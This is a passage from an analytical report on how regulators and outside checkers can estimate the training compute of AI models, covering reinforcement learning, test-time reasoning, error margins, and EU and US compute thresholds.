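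If the developer can document that it trained the model on another model's outputs, a high capability score is no longer good evidence that it under-reported compute. The score still matters for safety, because a distilled model can be as capable as one trained with far more compute. Erben and colleagues point out that the AI Act lets the authorities classify such a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities, even when its training compute is below the threshold.

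## How reinforcement learning and test-time reasoning weaken the link between scores and compute

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, weaken the link between scores and compute even without distillation from a teacher model. OpenAI introduced the first, o1, in September 2024. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which uses compute that a count of pretraining tokens leaves out. The models also use more compute on each answer, which raises their scores but isn't training compute. Multiplying parameters by tokens can therefore underestimate training compute, while working back from benchmark scores can greatly overestimate it.

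### Learning from sampled attempts

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the best-documented example. DeepSeek-AI started from V3's base checkpoint and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers software can check. At each training step, the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or 512 in all. An attempt earned a reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning in the required format. The method in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) compares each attempt with the others at the same question:

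advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and, ignoring the format reward, correct attempts earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantage is 1.7 for a correct attempt and −0.6 for a wrong one. The software adjusts the parameters to make the correct attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable, and the updated model writes the next batch. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME, a competition mathematics exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, although DeepSeek-AI never taught it how to reason.

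If all 16 attempts at a question are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) therefore drop such questions from the update. They also stop using any problem that the model solves at least 90% of the time. The model has already used compute to write the dropped attempts.

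### Counting the operations

Writing an attempt takes only a forward pass, or about 2N operations per token, and training on it takes the 6N of the 6ND rule. If the model writes G tokens and trains on a share f of them, the total is

C ≈ 2N × G + 6N × f × G = 2N × G × (1 + 3f)

If the model trains on every token it generates, each token takes 8N operations, a quarter of them for generation. If it trains on only a tenth of the tokens, the average falls to 2.6N operations per generated token, 77% of them for generation. Some developers also use a reward model, a second model that grades the answers. If it is the same size, it adds about 2N operations for every token it processes. DeepSeek-AI used a reward model with R1's architecture for general questions, where software can't check the answer.

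The European Commission and Erben and colleagues both count the compute used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning as training compute, but the 6ND rule leaves it out if D covers only pretraining tokens. DeepSeek-V3 was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning on another 11 trillion tokens, at 8N FLOP per token, would double its training compute without changing the shape of its weights or its pretraining token count. About 23 trillion reinforcement learning tokens would take its total training compute past the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

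The number of training problems is no guide to how much compute reinforcement learning took, because a model can attempt each problem many times. Khatri and colleagues used 100,000 chip hours to train one model on about 52,000 mathematics problems, or roughly two chip hours per problem.

### DeepSeek-R1's published figures

*DeepSeek-R1* lists 101,000 H800 GPU-hours for training R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data and 41,000 for training R1 itself. The total of 147,000 hours costs $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour and equals 5.5% of the 2.664 million hours used to pretrain V3. But R1's weights started from V3's base checkpoint, not from R1-Zero, so an official count might treat R1-Zero as a separate model and exclude its training. That would leave 46,000 hours, or 1.7% of V3's pretraining.

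These hours are hard to convert into operations. If the chips had run as fast as in V3's pretraining, about 386 trillion FLOP per second, R1-Zero would have used 1.4×10^23 FLOP. But they were probably slower, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. The training settings allow a separate estimate. R1-Zero generated 5.3 million attempts (10,400 × 512), which grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens long. If they averaged 5,000 tokens, training on all 27 billion tokens took 7.9×10^21 FLOP. That is about one-eighteenth of the estimate from chip hours and would mean the chips ran at about 2% of their 16-bit peak.

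| Basis of the estimate | Compute (FLOP) | Share of V3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: attempts averaging 5,000 tokens | 7.9×10^21 | 0.2% |
| R1-Zero: chip hours at pretraining speed | 1.4×10^23 | 3.8% |
| R1-Zero: every attempt at the maximum length | 1.6×10^23 | 4% |
| All stages: chip hours at pretraining speed | 2.0×10^23 | 5.5% |
| Outside estimate for R1 | 6×10^23 | 16% |

The third row includes the attention step, which more than doubles the operations per token on texts of 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. The outside estimate of 6×10^23 FLOP comes from The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, which describes Epoch AI's use of it, and is close to the 20% share that Erben and colleagues give. It looks too high because, spread over 147,000 chip-hours, it would require 1.1 quadrillion FLOP per second from each chip, which is above the H800's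 16-bit peak. 8-bit work could run faster, but text generation usually runs far below peak speed.

Comparing hardware and parameter estimates worked well for V3's pretraining, but it is therefore a much weaker check on reinforcement learning. A developer could strengthen it by publishing the number of attempts, their average length and the share used in updates, so that anyone could apply the formula.

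### Larger shares at xAI and OpenAI

R1 is a poor guide to later models because developers scaled up reinforcement learning quickly. OpenAI has said that it trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* takes this to mean compute for reasoning training, and notes that o3 came out four months after o1.

Scaling up reinforcement learning adds little to total compute at first. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pretraining compute, a tenfold increase raises the total by about 9%. A second tenfold increase makes the two stages equal in compute, and a third brings the total to 11 times pretraining. A checker who counts only pretraining would underestimate the total by about 1% at the start and by a factor of 11 after the third increase.

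xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) says that the company ran reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips, with over ten times the compute it had used before. According to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, an article for The Information, xAI put the increase over Grok 3 at ten times. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, points to a chart from xAI's launch video that suggests the two stages used about equal compute. If so, the 6ND rule applied to Grok 4's pretraining tokens would find half the total.

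xAI published no operation count, however, and "scale" could refer to chips or chip hours. If its reinforcement learning used chips as inefficiently as the 5,000-token estimate implies for R1-Zero, equal chip hours would mean that reinforcement learning took only about 5% of the operations. Launch claims don't settle the matter. R&D World quotes Elon Musk as saying that Grok 4 had 100 times more training than Grok 2, which gives a checker a ratio but no starting figure.

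Reinforcement learning and test-time reasoning can let a model outperform one trained with more compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding, although it very likely used less training compute. Until then, most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, the new reasoning methods let a developer cut pretraining compute tenfold and reach the same performance. In its illustration, a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train performs no better than one that costs $20 million and $2 million, so a checker could not tell from their scores that the first used about nine times as much compute.

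OpenAI could have applied the same reinforcement learning methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it didn't because those methods take many experiments, larger models generate attempts more slowly, and competitors were pressing it to release something soon. The comparison covers only final training runs. OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included, but the official counts exclude them.

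The figures for both models are estimates, and the one for GPT-4.5 is especially uncertain. Epoch AI's *OpenAI compute spend* estimates that its training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 40% of the chips' peak 16-bit performance, that is 1.2×10^26 to 5.6×10^26 FLOP, or 2 to 9 times the 6.4×10^25 in Epoch AI's list of large models. The midpoint, 2.6×10^26, is close to the 2.5×10^26 (6.7 times GPT-4o's 3.8×10^25) implied by the capability index if OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o equally efficiently. The agreement may be luck, since the GPT-4o figure is an estimate from benchmark scores.

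### How scores rise with reinforcement-learning compute

Pretraining has scaling laws that researchers have tested for years. Reinforcement learning had no comparable method until Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip hours looking for one. They trained mainly a model with 8 billion parameters, and every 100 steps they measured the share of 1,000 held-out problems that it solved. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

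R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R is the share of problems solved after C chip hours, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling that training approaches. C_mid is the compute that gives half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. When fitted to the first 50,000 chip hours of the largest run, the formula closely predicted the results up to 100,000 chip hours.

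This is good evidence that a developer can forecast its own training, but an outsider who wants to work back from a score to the compute faces the same problem as with a saturated benchmark. Solving for C gives

C = C_mid × ((R − R₀) ÷ (A − R))^(1/B)

Suppose a model starts at 0.20, has a ceiling of 0.61 and now scores 0.58, and B is 2, about the value Khatri and colleagues found for their best recipe. The formula then gives 3.6 × C_mid. They also found that the fitted ceiling varied by about 0.02 either way across three identical runs, so the answer could be anywhere from 2.8 to 6.2 × C_mid.

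A curve relating scores to reinforcement-learning compute can cause a large error if it was fitted to a different training recipe. In one experiment, computing the model's final layer in 32-bit instead of 16-bit format raised the score at which the curve levels off from 0.52 to 0.61. A checker using the lower curve would wrongly conclude that no amount of compute could produce a score of 0.58. Allowing longer attempts or starting from a stronger model also raised the ceiling. Llama 4 Scout, which has 17 billion active parameters, overtook an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Each curve therefore holds only for one model and one set of training problems, and the held-out problems used for scoring come from the developer's own collection.

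### One set of weights, several scores

Test-time reasoning further weakens the link between scores and training compute, because a user can change the score without any training. Many commercial models have an effort setting that controls how long they reason. A developer can also run several attempts in parallel and combine them, as xAI does in Grok 4 Heavy. When R1-Zero answered each AIME question 16 times and gave its most common answer, its score rose from 77.9% to 86.7%. If AIME scores rise by 17 points per tenfold increase in training compute, as MATH Level 5 scores do on average, the compute estimate from the higher score would be about 3.3 times the estimate from the lower one, even though the weights are identical.

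By Epoch AI's slope for GPQA Diamond, 12 points per tenfold increase in training compute, a gain of G points from reasoning makes the training compute look larger by a factor of

10^(G ÷ 12)

The table applies this to two pairs of models, using scores from *DeepSeek-R1*. R1 and V3 share the same pretraining, and GPT-4o is o1's likely predecessor.

| Models | GPQA Diamond | Implied increase in training compute | SimpleQA (short factual questions) |
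|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 59.1% and 71.5% | 11× | 24.9% and 30.1% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 49.9% and 75.7% | 140× | 38.2% and 47.0% |

A checker who used V3 as the reference for R1 would estimate 3.6×10^25 FLOP, well above the AI Act's threshold. The true total is at most about 3.5×10^24 FLOP, counting all 147,000 chip hours and assuming the chips ran at pretraining speed. OpenAI hasn't published o1's compute, but Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's gains to a new training method rather than to much more training compute. The o1 score also comes from OpenAI itself, and the straight-line fit for GPQA is less reliable over a gain as large as 26 points.

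The size of the error depends on the benchmark. Between V3 and R1, scores rose by 30 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, but by only 2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They fell by 3 on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format. A compute estimate based on the median of several benchmarks would therefore depend on whether the set favours mathematics and coding or general knowledge.

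Effort settings aren't comparable between models either. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens at high effort to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025. That December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score at low effort with about 5 million, though each token cost more, so the total cost fell only threefold. Testing every model at its "high" setting would still give some many times more tokens than others. Recording token counts alongside scores avoids this.

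### Exchange rates between training and test-time compute

A checker could correct for reasoning if researchers knew how much test-time compute has the same effect as a given amount of training compute. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, derives an exchange rate from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One shows that 100 times more reinforcement-learning compute raised o1's AIME score from about 33% to 66%. The other shows that 100 times more test-time compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. Both charts plot compute on a logarithmic scale, and the slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep. A developer would therefore need 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute to match the gain from 100 times more test-time compute.

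Other data roughly fit this. OpenAI's chart for o3 shows scores rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute. After a tenfold increase in that compute, o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, as Ord's rule predicts.

For pretraining, Ord relies on two earlier estimates, one from a study of board-game programs. Both suggest that 1,000 times more test-time compute is worth about 100 times more training compute, so each order of magnitude at test time is worth about two-thirds of one in pretraining. The table applies these rates to several increases in the number of tokens per answer.

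| Increase in tokens per answer | Reinforcement-learning compute with the same effect | Pretraining compute with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | about 10× | 2× |
| 10× | 100× | 5× |
| 30× | 900× | 10× |
| 100× | 10,000× | 22× |
| 1,000× | 1,000,000× | 100× |

In Ord's interpretation, reinforcement learning let Claude 3.7 Sonnet make good use of reasoning about 30 times as long as its predecessor's. In the table, this counts as ten times the pretraining compute, which is in line with Epoch AI's estimate of the saving from reasoning methods and with the 11× figure for R1. A correction of about 10× therefore seems reasonable for early reasoning models, but it can be far too small for one model on one benchmark, as the 140× figure for o1 shows.

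The rate for reinforcement learning is less certain. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI warns that his slopes come from a few points on charts whose details outsiders can't check, and advises treating the 10,000× figure cautiously. Better algorithms can also change the slope. Performance rose more than twice as steeply with compute under Khatri and colleagues' recipe as under GRPO, the method DeepSeek used, though at much lower compute than o1 or o3. If OpenAI's slope doubled, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would help as much as a tenfold increase in test-time compute, and the 10,000× would fall to 100×.

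Ord's data cover the full range only for AIME. He finds that scores on reasoning-heavy benchmarks commonly rise from 20% to 80% with 100 times more test-time compute, but some models level off earlier. Scores on factual questions probably rise less, so a checker who applied the AIME rate to them would correct too much.

### Ways to remove the effect of reasoning

The simplest remedy is to turn reasoning off or limit every model to the same number of tokens, which should remove most of the error. In the data Ord plots for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the earlier model without reasoning training scored only slightly below the newer one's trend at an equal token count. A shared limit is better than turning reasoning off, because models can also reason in their visible answers. Epoch AI, for example, prompts every model to think step by step on GPQA. Some models don't allow reasoning to be turned off,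 and a limit that cuts their working short could lower their scores more than those of models trained to answer briefly.

This test estimates roughly the pretraining compute, but the law also counts reinforcement learning. If Grok 4 used equal compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning, the estimate would omit most of the reinforcement learning compute, or up to half the total. The better the test removes the effect of reasoning training, the less useful it is for estimating how much of that training there was.

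Testing the base checkpoint can estimate pretraining compute, but it doesn't measure the compute used for reinforcement learning afterwards. R1 and V3 come from the same checkpoint, so its loss and scores give the same estimate for both. The test also depends on the developer publishing the checkpoint or giving it to a regulator, and on evidence that the released model descends from it. Reasoning models can also affect a base model's scores, since its pretraining text may include worked solutions they wrote.

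A separate curve for reasoning models would allow a fairer comparison, but there are few models to fit it to. Erben and colleagues note that, when they wrote in 2025, DeepSeek was the only developer of such models that had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute. The curve would also have to account for at least two kinds of compute, pretraining and reinforcement learning, because models with very different mixtures can reach the same score. In Epoch AI's illustration, training runs costing $22 million and $202 million in total reach equal performance. The reference models would also become outdated quickly, since OpenAI's tenfold increase between o1 and o3 took four months, and new recipes can raise the ceiling that a curve approaches.

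Tests of memorised facts are less sensitive to reasoning. R1 scored 5 points higher than V3 on SimpleQA, which tests recall, and 12 points higher on GPQA Diamond, while o1 scored 9 and 26 points higher than GPT-4o. The checker still has to hold the thinking setting constant, because the thinking modes tested earlier sometimes changed the recall-based size estimate severalfold. Recall also indicates the number of parameters, which reinforcement learning doesn't change. Two models with the same pretrained weights would give similar estimates even if one had no further training and the other used as much compute again on reinforcement learning. To tell them apart, a checker would need the developer's records of sampled tokens or independent evidence of the chip hours.

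## Whether the checks are precise enough to enforce compute thresholds

Under a legal threshold, a developer's duties depend on whether its model's training compute is above or below a set amount. An estimate with a threefold error can be precise enough to classify a model far above the threshold but not one close to it. A regulator also needs less evidence to ask a developer for records than to fine it.

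### Thresholds in December 2026

| Threshold | Where it applies | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | European Union | The Commission treats the model as general-purpose if it generates language, or images or video from text |
| One-third of the original model's compute | European Union | A company that modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties |
| 10^25 FLOP | European Union | The law presumes systemic risk, and the developer must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents |
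| 10^26 operations | California since January 2026, New York from January 2027 | Duties on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting |

The AI Act's 10^25 threshold hasn't changed since the Act became law. The Commission's online copy, AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, includes amendments up to 27 July 2026 and still gives that figure. The article requires the Commission to change the threshold when technical developments make that necessary.

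The 10^23 FLOP threshold comes from European Commission guidelines, which don't bind developers but set out how the Commission will enforce the Act. The Commission chose the number as typical of models with about a billion parameters. For eight unnamed models of roughly that size, it calculated between 7.5×10^22 and 6.5×10^23 FLOP. The threshold is only indicative, so the rules exclude a model that used 10^24 FLOP if it can only transcribe speech, and they cover an unusually versatile model that used less than 10^23.

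The one-third rule compares the compute a company uses to modify someone else's model with a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3×10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3×10^22 for any other. Outsiders can often check this rule more easily than the fixed thresholds. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the parameter count N, so N cancels out of the ratio, and outsiders need only judge whether the modifier used more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of Llama 3.3 70B took about 0.02% of the original compute. Even if that estimate were a thousand times too low, the true share would be 20%, still under a third.

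California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most powerful models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The California and New York laws set their thresholds at 10^26 operations. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would use the same 10^26 threshold, but its sponsors were still rewriting it in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

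### The Commission's 30% margin

The European Commission lets developers estimate their compute by any method, provided that in their best judgement the result is "accurate within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". If a developer reports 8×10^24 FLOP, the true figure should lie between 5.6×10^24 and 1.04×10^25. A model is therefore clearly below the 10^25 threshold only if its reported figure is under about 7.7×10^24, and clearly above it only if the reported figure is over about 1.4×10^25.

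The Commission allows this 30% margin partly because developers must estimate their compute before pretraining starts. A developer that expects to cross 10^25 must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing it will. One that expects to stay below must track its compute throughout training and notify the Commission if the total crosses the threshold. The notification must state the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3×10^25, which is more precise than that margin supports.

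A developer that measures its chips' performance can probably stay within the margin, but one that assumes a typical value may not. In one of the Commission's examples, training a model took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. The Commission assumes that the chips ran at 50% of their peak speed and gets 6.5×10^23 FLOP. At 30%, the low end of Epoch AI's usual range, the estimate would be about 4×10^23 FLOP, or 40% less.

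Disagreement about what to count can make a much larger difference. For Llama 4 Maverick, counting the compute used to run its teacher model could raise the total about sevenfold.

The margin applies to developers, who have the records. Outsiders would struggle to meet it even for well-documented models, because the two kinds of estimate that Erben and colleagues compared differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

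### Combining errors in parameters and tokens

As explained earlier, independent errors in parameters and tokens partly cancel. For factor errors a and b, the combined factor is

10^√((log₁₀ a)² + (log₁₀ b)²)

Suppose the parameter and token estimates have independent errors, each with a 90% interval of 3× either way. The base-10 logarithm of 3 is 0.477, so the combined 90% interval is 10^(0.477 × √2) = 10^0.675, or 4.7× either way, rather than the 9× from multiplying the two factors.

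| Error in parameters | Error in tokens | Error in compute |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3× | 3× |
| 1.5× | 3× | 3.2× |
| 3× | 3× | 4.7× |
| 3× | 10× | 12.8× |

The larger error accounts for most of the uncertainty in the compute estimate. If the token count is uncertain by 3× and the parameter count by 1.5×, eliminating the parameter error reduces the combined uncertainty only from 3.2× to 3×. A checker should therefore focus on whichever number is less certain, which for an open model is nearly always the token count.

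The calculation fails when the two errors have a common cause. A checker who knows nothing about the training data might assume 20 tokens per parameter, following the rule of thumb mentioned earlier. Substituting D = 20N into the 6ND rule gives

C ≈ 120 × N²

so a 3× error in the parameter count becomes a 9× error in compute. For an estimate of 100 billion active parameters, the formula gives 1.2×10^24 FLOP. If the true number is 300 billion, it gives 1.1×10^25, which is over the EU threshold. Both inputs also share an error when they come from one unreliable leak, or from a developer that has understated both.

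Errors with a common cause can also cancel. For example, a checker who knows the total operations from chip hours might divide them by 6N to estimate the tokens. Multiplying those tokens by 6N then returns the original total, however wrong N was. If the two errors are only partly correlated, with correlation ρ, the sum inside the square root gains the term 2ρ × log₁₀ a × log₁₀ b. For two 3× errors, a correlation of 0.5 raises the combined error from 4.7× to 6.7×, and a correlation of −0.5 lowers it to 3×.

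### When a benchmark estimate adds information

A checker who has two independent estimates of compute can average them, giving more weight to the more precise one. Suppose the estimate from parameters and tokens has an error of 4.7×, and an estimate from benchmark scores has an error of 5×, the upper end of what Epoch AI found in its tests. The weighted average has an error of about 3.1×. A second estimate helps much less if it is imprecise. For example, combining an estimate that has a 3× error with one that has a 10× error reduces the error only to 2.7×.

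Averaging a benchmark-based compute estimate with one based on token count works only if the benchmark estimate adds new evidence. If the token count itself comes from a compute estimate based on the same benchmark scores, averaging counts those scores twice. Averaging also assumes that each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, which is often untrue of benchmark estimates. Distillation, reasoning and newer training methods all push them upwards, so averaging raises the result while making it look more precise.

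A benchmark estimate is therefore most useful for a closed model with little other evidence, when the reference models are recent and the checker has limited how long each model reasons. For an open model with a published token count, it adds almost nothing to the estimate of compute. A gap between the two estimates can still suggest that something is missing from the developer's account, but it has to be large, because with errors of 4.7× and 5×, two estimates of the same quantity will differ by up to 9.4× in 90% of cases by chance alone.

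### The confidence that a model crossed the line

If an estimate has a 90% interval of 3× either way, there is a 5% chance that the true value lies below the interval and a 5% chance that it lies above. A checker can therefore be 95% confident that a model passed the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP if the estimate is at least 3×10^25, and 95% confident that it stayed below the threshold if the estimate is at most 3.3×10^24. With an interval of 10× either way, the estimate has to be at least 10^26 or at most 10^24 for the same confidence.

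For other values, let X be the estimate, T the threshold and F the error factor. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the probability that the true compute is above the threshold is

Φ(1.645 × log(X ÷ T) ÷ log F)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The table gives the results for the EU threshold.

| Estimate (FLOP) | Chance of being over 10^25, 3× error | Chance of being over 10^25, 10× error |
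|---|---|---|
| 3×10^24 | 4% | 19% |
| 5×10^24 | 15% | 31% |
| 10^25 | 50% | 50% |
| 2×10^25 | 85% | 69% |
| 3×10^25 | 95% | 78% |
| 5×10^25 | 99% | 87% |
| 10^26 | almost 100% | 95% |

Every figure in the first column is ten times higher for the American laws. An estimate with a 3× error would have to reach 3×10^26 for 95% confidence, and one with a 10× error would have to reach 10^27.

These probabilities also assume that, before seeing the evidence, the checker considered any amount of compute equally likely on a logarithmic scale. But small models are more common than large ones, so a high estimate is more likely to be an overestimate of a smaller model than the table implies. If the number of models falls threefold with every tenfold increase in compute, the checker should divide an estimate by about 1.2 when its error is 3× and by about 2.5 when its error is 10×. An estimate with a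 10× error would then have to reach 2.5×10^26 for 95% confidence that the model crossed 10^25.

### False alarms and misses

A regulator that uses these estimates has to pick a cut-off above which it will act. A lower cut-off catches more models that exceeded the compute threshold but also flags more that didn't. The next table shows the chance that a model's estimate exceeds the cut-off, depending on its true compute. For each level of error, it covers two cut-offs, the threshold itself and the estimate that gives 95% confidence.

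| True compute (FLOP) | 3× error, cut-off 10^25 | 3× error, cut-off 3×10^25 | 10× error, cut-off 10^25 | 10× error, cut-off 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10^24 (below the line) | 15% | 0.4% | 31% | 2% |
| 2×10^25 (above the line) | 85% | 27% | 69% | 13% |
| 5×10^25 (above the line) | 99% | 78% | 87% | 31% |

With a 3× error and the strict cut-off, the regulator would almost never accuse a developer that used half the threshold, but it would miss 73% of the models that used twice the threshold. With a 10× error, it would miss 87% of models at twice the threshold and 69% of those at five times the threshold. The low cut-off would miss far fewer, but it would wrongly flag between 15% and 31% of models at half the threshold.

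A developer that wants to avoid the rules can also work out these odds. It would gain most by training a model slightly over the threshold and reporting compute slightly under it, where outside estimates are least reliable. Under-reporting the compute of a model that used 10^26 FLOP would be far riskier.

### How many models fall near the line

The uncertain band matters less if few models are in it. The 18 models below came out between 2023 and early 2025. Epoch AI has published compute figures for all of them except DeepSeek-V3, whose figure comes from the 6ND rule.

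| Training compute (FLOP) | Models |
|---|---|
| 1.0 to 3.3×10^24 | DeepSeek-V2, DeepSeek-V2.5, Qwen2, DeepSeek-V3 |
| 7.9×10^24 | Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B |
| 1.0 to 1.2×10^25 | Inflection-2.5, Mistral Large, GLM-4 |
| 1.6 to 2.1×10^25 | Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Nemotron-4 340B, GPT-4 |
| 3.6 to 6.4×10^25 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4.5 |

Suppose the figures are right and a checker had to place each model above or below 10^25 with 95% confidence. The number of models too close to the line depends on the checker's error:

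| Error | Uncertain band (FLOP) | Models in the band |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (the developer's margin) | 7.7×10^24 to 1.4×10^25 | 6 of 18 |
| 3× | 3.3×10^24 to 3×10^25 | 10 of 18 |
| 4.7× | 2.1×10^24 to 4.7×10^25 | 15 of 18 |
| 10× | 10^24 to 10^26 | all 18 |

The table isn't a random sample, because researchers had reason to examine models near the threshold. A full list would include many tiny models that any check could clear. Several of the figures are also estimates by outsiders. Still, the table suggests that a method with a 10× error could not have shown whether any of these models was above the threshold, and that six were so close that their developers' own estimates might not have shown it either. All 18 came out before August 2025, so their developers have until August 2027 to comply with the AI Act if they still offer the models in the EU.

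None of the 18 figures exceeds the American threshold of 10^26. But Epoch AI separately estimated GPT-4.5's training compute at 1.2×10^26 to 5.6×10^26, based on chips and training time, so the two estimates for this model fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

The number of models in the EU's uncertain band is likely to grow. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Bertin Martens of the Brussels think tank Bruegel expects hundreds in the next few years (聯合新聞網, *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*). If 200 models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, a 3× error in the compute estimates would leave about 64 of them too close to the threshold to classify, and a 10× error would leave about 133.

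### Open and closed models

Checks are much more precise for models with public weights, because the parameter count and the number of active parameters are then known.

| What the checker needs | Open weights | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | exact count | within about 3.2×, from factual recall |
| Share of parameters active | in the configuration file | unknown; 1 in 18 to 1 in 33 for recent open mixture-of-experts models |
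| Pretraining tokens | the developer's figure, or roughly 10 to 150 trillion | the same |
| Reinforcement-learning tokens | the developer's figure, if any | the same |

If the developer of an open model honestly publishes the model's token count, the estimate of pretraining compute can be accurate to within about 10%. Without a token count, the cautious range of 10 to 150 trillion tokens means the estimate could be off by a factor of 3.9 in either direction, so it has to reach 3.9×10^25 FLOP to give 95% confidence that the model exceeded a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

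For a closed model, combining the errors in total size, active share and tokens gives about 6.1×, so the estimate has to reach 6.1×10^25. This assumes the checker is right that the model is a mixture of experts. If it uses all its parameters for every token, the estimate will be about 24 times too low. Neither figure allows for a large reinforcement-learning stage, which could double the total for a closed or an open model.

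The law requires the least documentation for some of the models that outsiders can check best. According to the European Commission's guidelines, developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to write technical documentation for the authorities unless the model poses systemic risk. They still have to publish a summary of the training data, which gives at least a size range for the text. This exemption ends once a model crosses 10^25 FLOP. Open developers therefore have an extra reason to stay below the threshold, and the Commission may have to rely on the weights and the summary to decide whether they did.

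### The debate over thresholds and their verification

People disagree about whether regulators should use compute thresholds at all, and the answer affects how precise the checks must be. In a 2024 paper, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that training compute is the best available way to identify models that deserve a closer look, because regulators can measure it before a model is released and it tracks capabilities fairly well. They want regulators to use it as a first filter, followed by capability tests, and don't think compute alone should determine which safety measures a developer must take. On this view, a 3× error is tolerable because a wrongly flagged developer only faces the next stage of scrutiny.

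Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI developer Cohere, took the opposite side in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold will soon pick out the wrong models. Smaller models now often outperform older, larger ones, and techniques applied after pretraining can improve a model with little extra compute. If regulators use compute anyway, she prefers a threshold that moves with the distribution of current models, combined with other measures of risk.

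Defenders of thresholds can reply that a filter doesn't have to measure risk exactly, and that the AI Act lets the Commission classify a model on its capabilities, whatever its compute. This answers the objection only partly, because later review can correct a false alarm but may never reach a model below the threshold. Phi-4, the small distilled model that beat GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, used less than a tenth of the EU threshold, so even perfectly accurate compute reporting would not have brought it to a regulator's attention.

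Erben and colleagues, including Heim, acknowledge that the link between pretraining compute and capabilities has weakened. They propose using thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and regularly adjusting the thresholds to keep identifying that group. Ranking models by compute is easier than estimating how much each one used, because errors that affect every estimate equally, such as a wrong rate of algorithmic progress, don't change the order. Differences between developers still change it. Deciding whether a model ranked around 20th belongs in the group would be as hard as deciding whether a model near 10^25 FLOP is above that threshold today.

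Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. A higher threshold would cover fewer models, but it would probably make outside checks less precise. Many models near 10^25 FLOP have public weights, while most of those near 10^26 are closed, so the error for models near the threshold would be 6× instead of 3.9×.

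For declared training runs, Erben and colleagues suggest checking whether the compute estimates from hardware and from parameters agree. Based on their data, if the gaps between the two estimates average 1.4× and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about one honest developer in 20 would have a gap of more than 2.3×. Suppose a regulator investigates only gaps larger than that. If a developer reported its chip hours correctly but hid half of its tokens, the regulator would notice about 38% of the time. If the developer hid two-thirds, the regulator would notice about 74% of the time.

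A developer that changes both reports to match would pass every time, and the test does not cover undeclared runs. Erben and colleagues treat these as a separate problem and discuss protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

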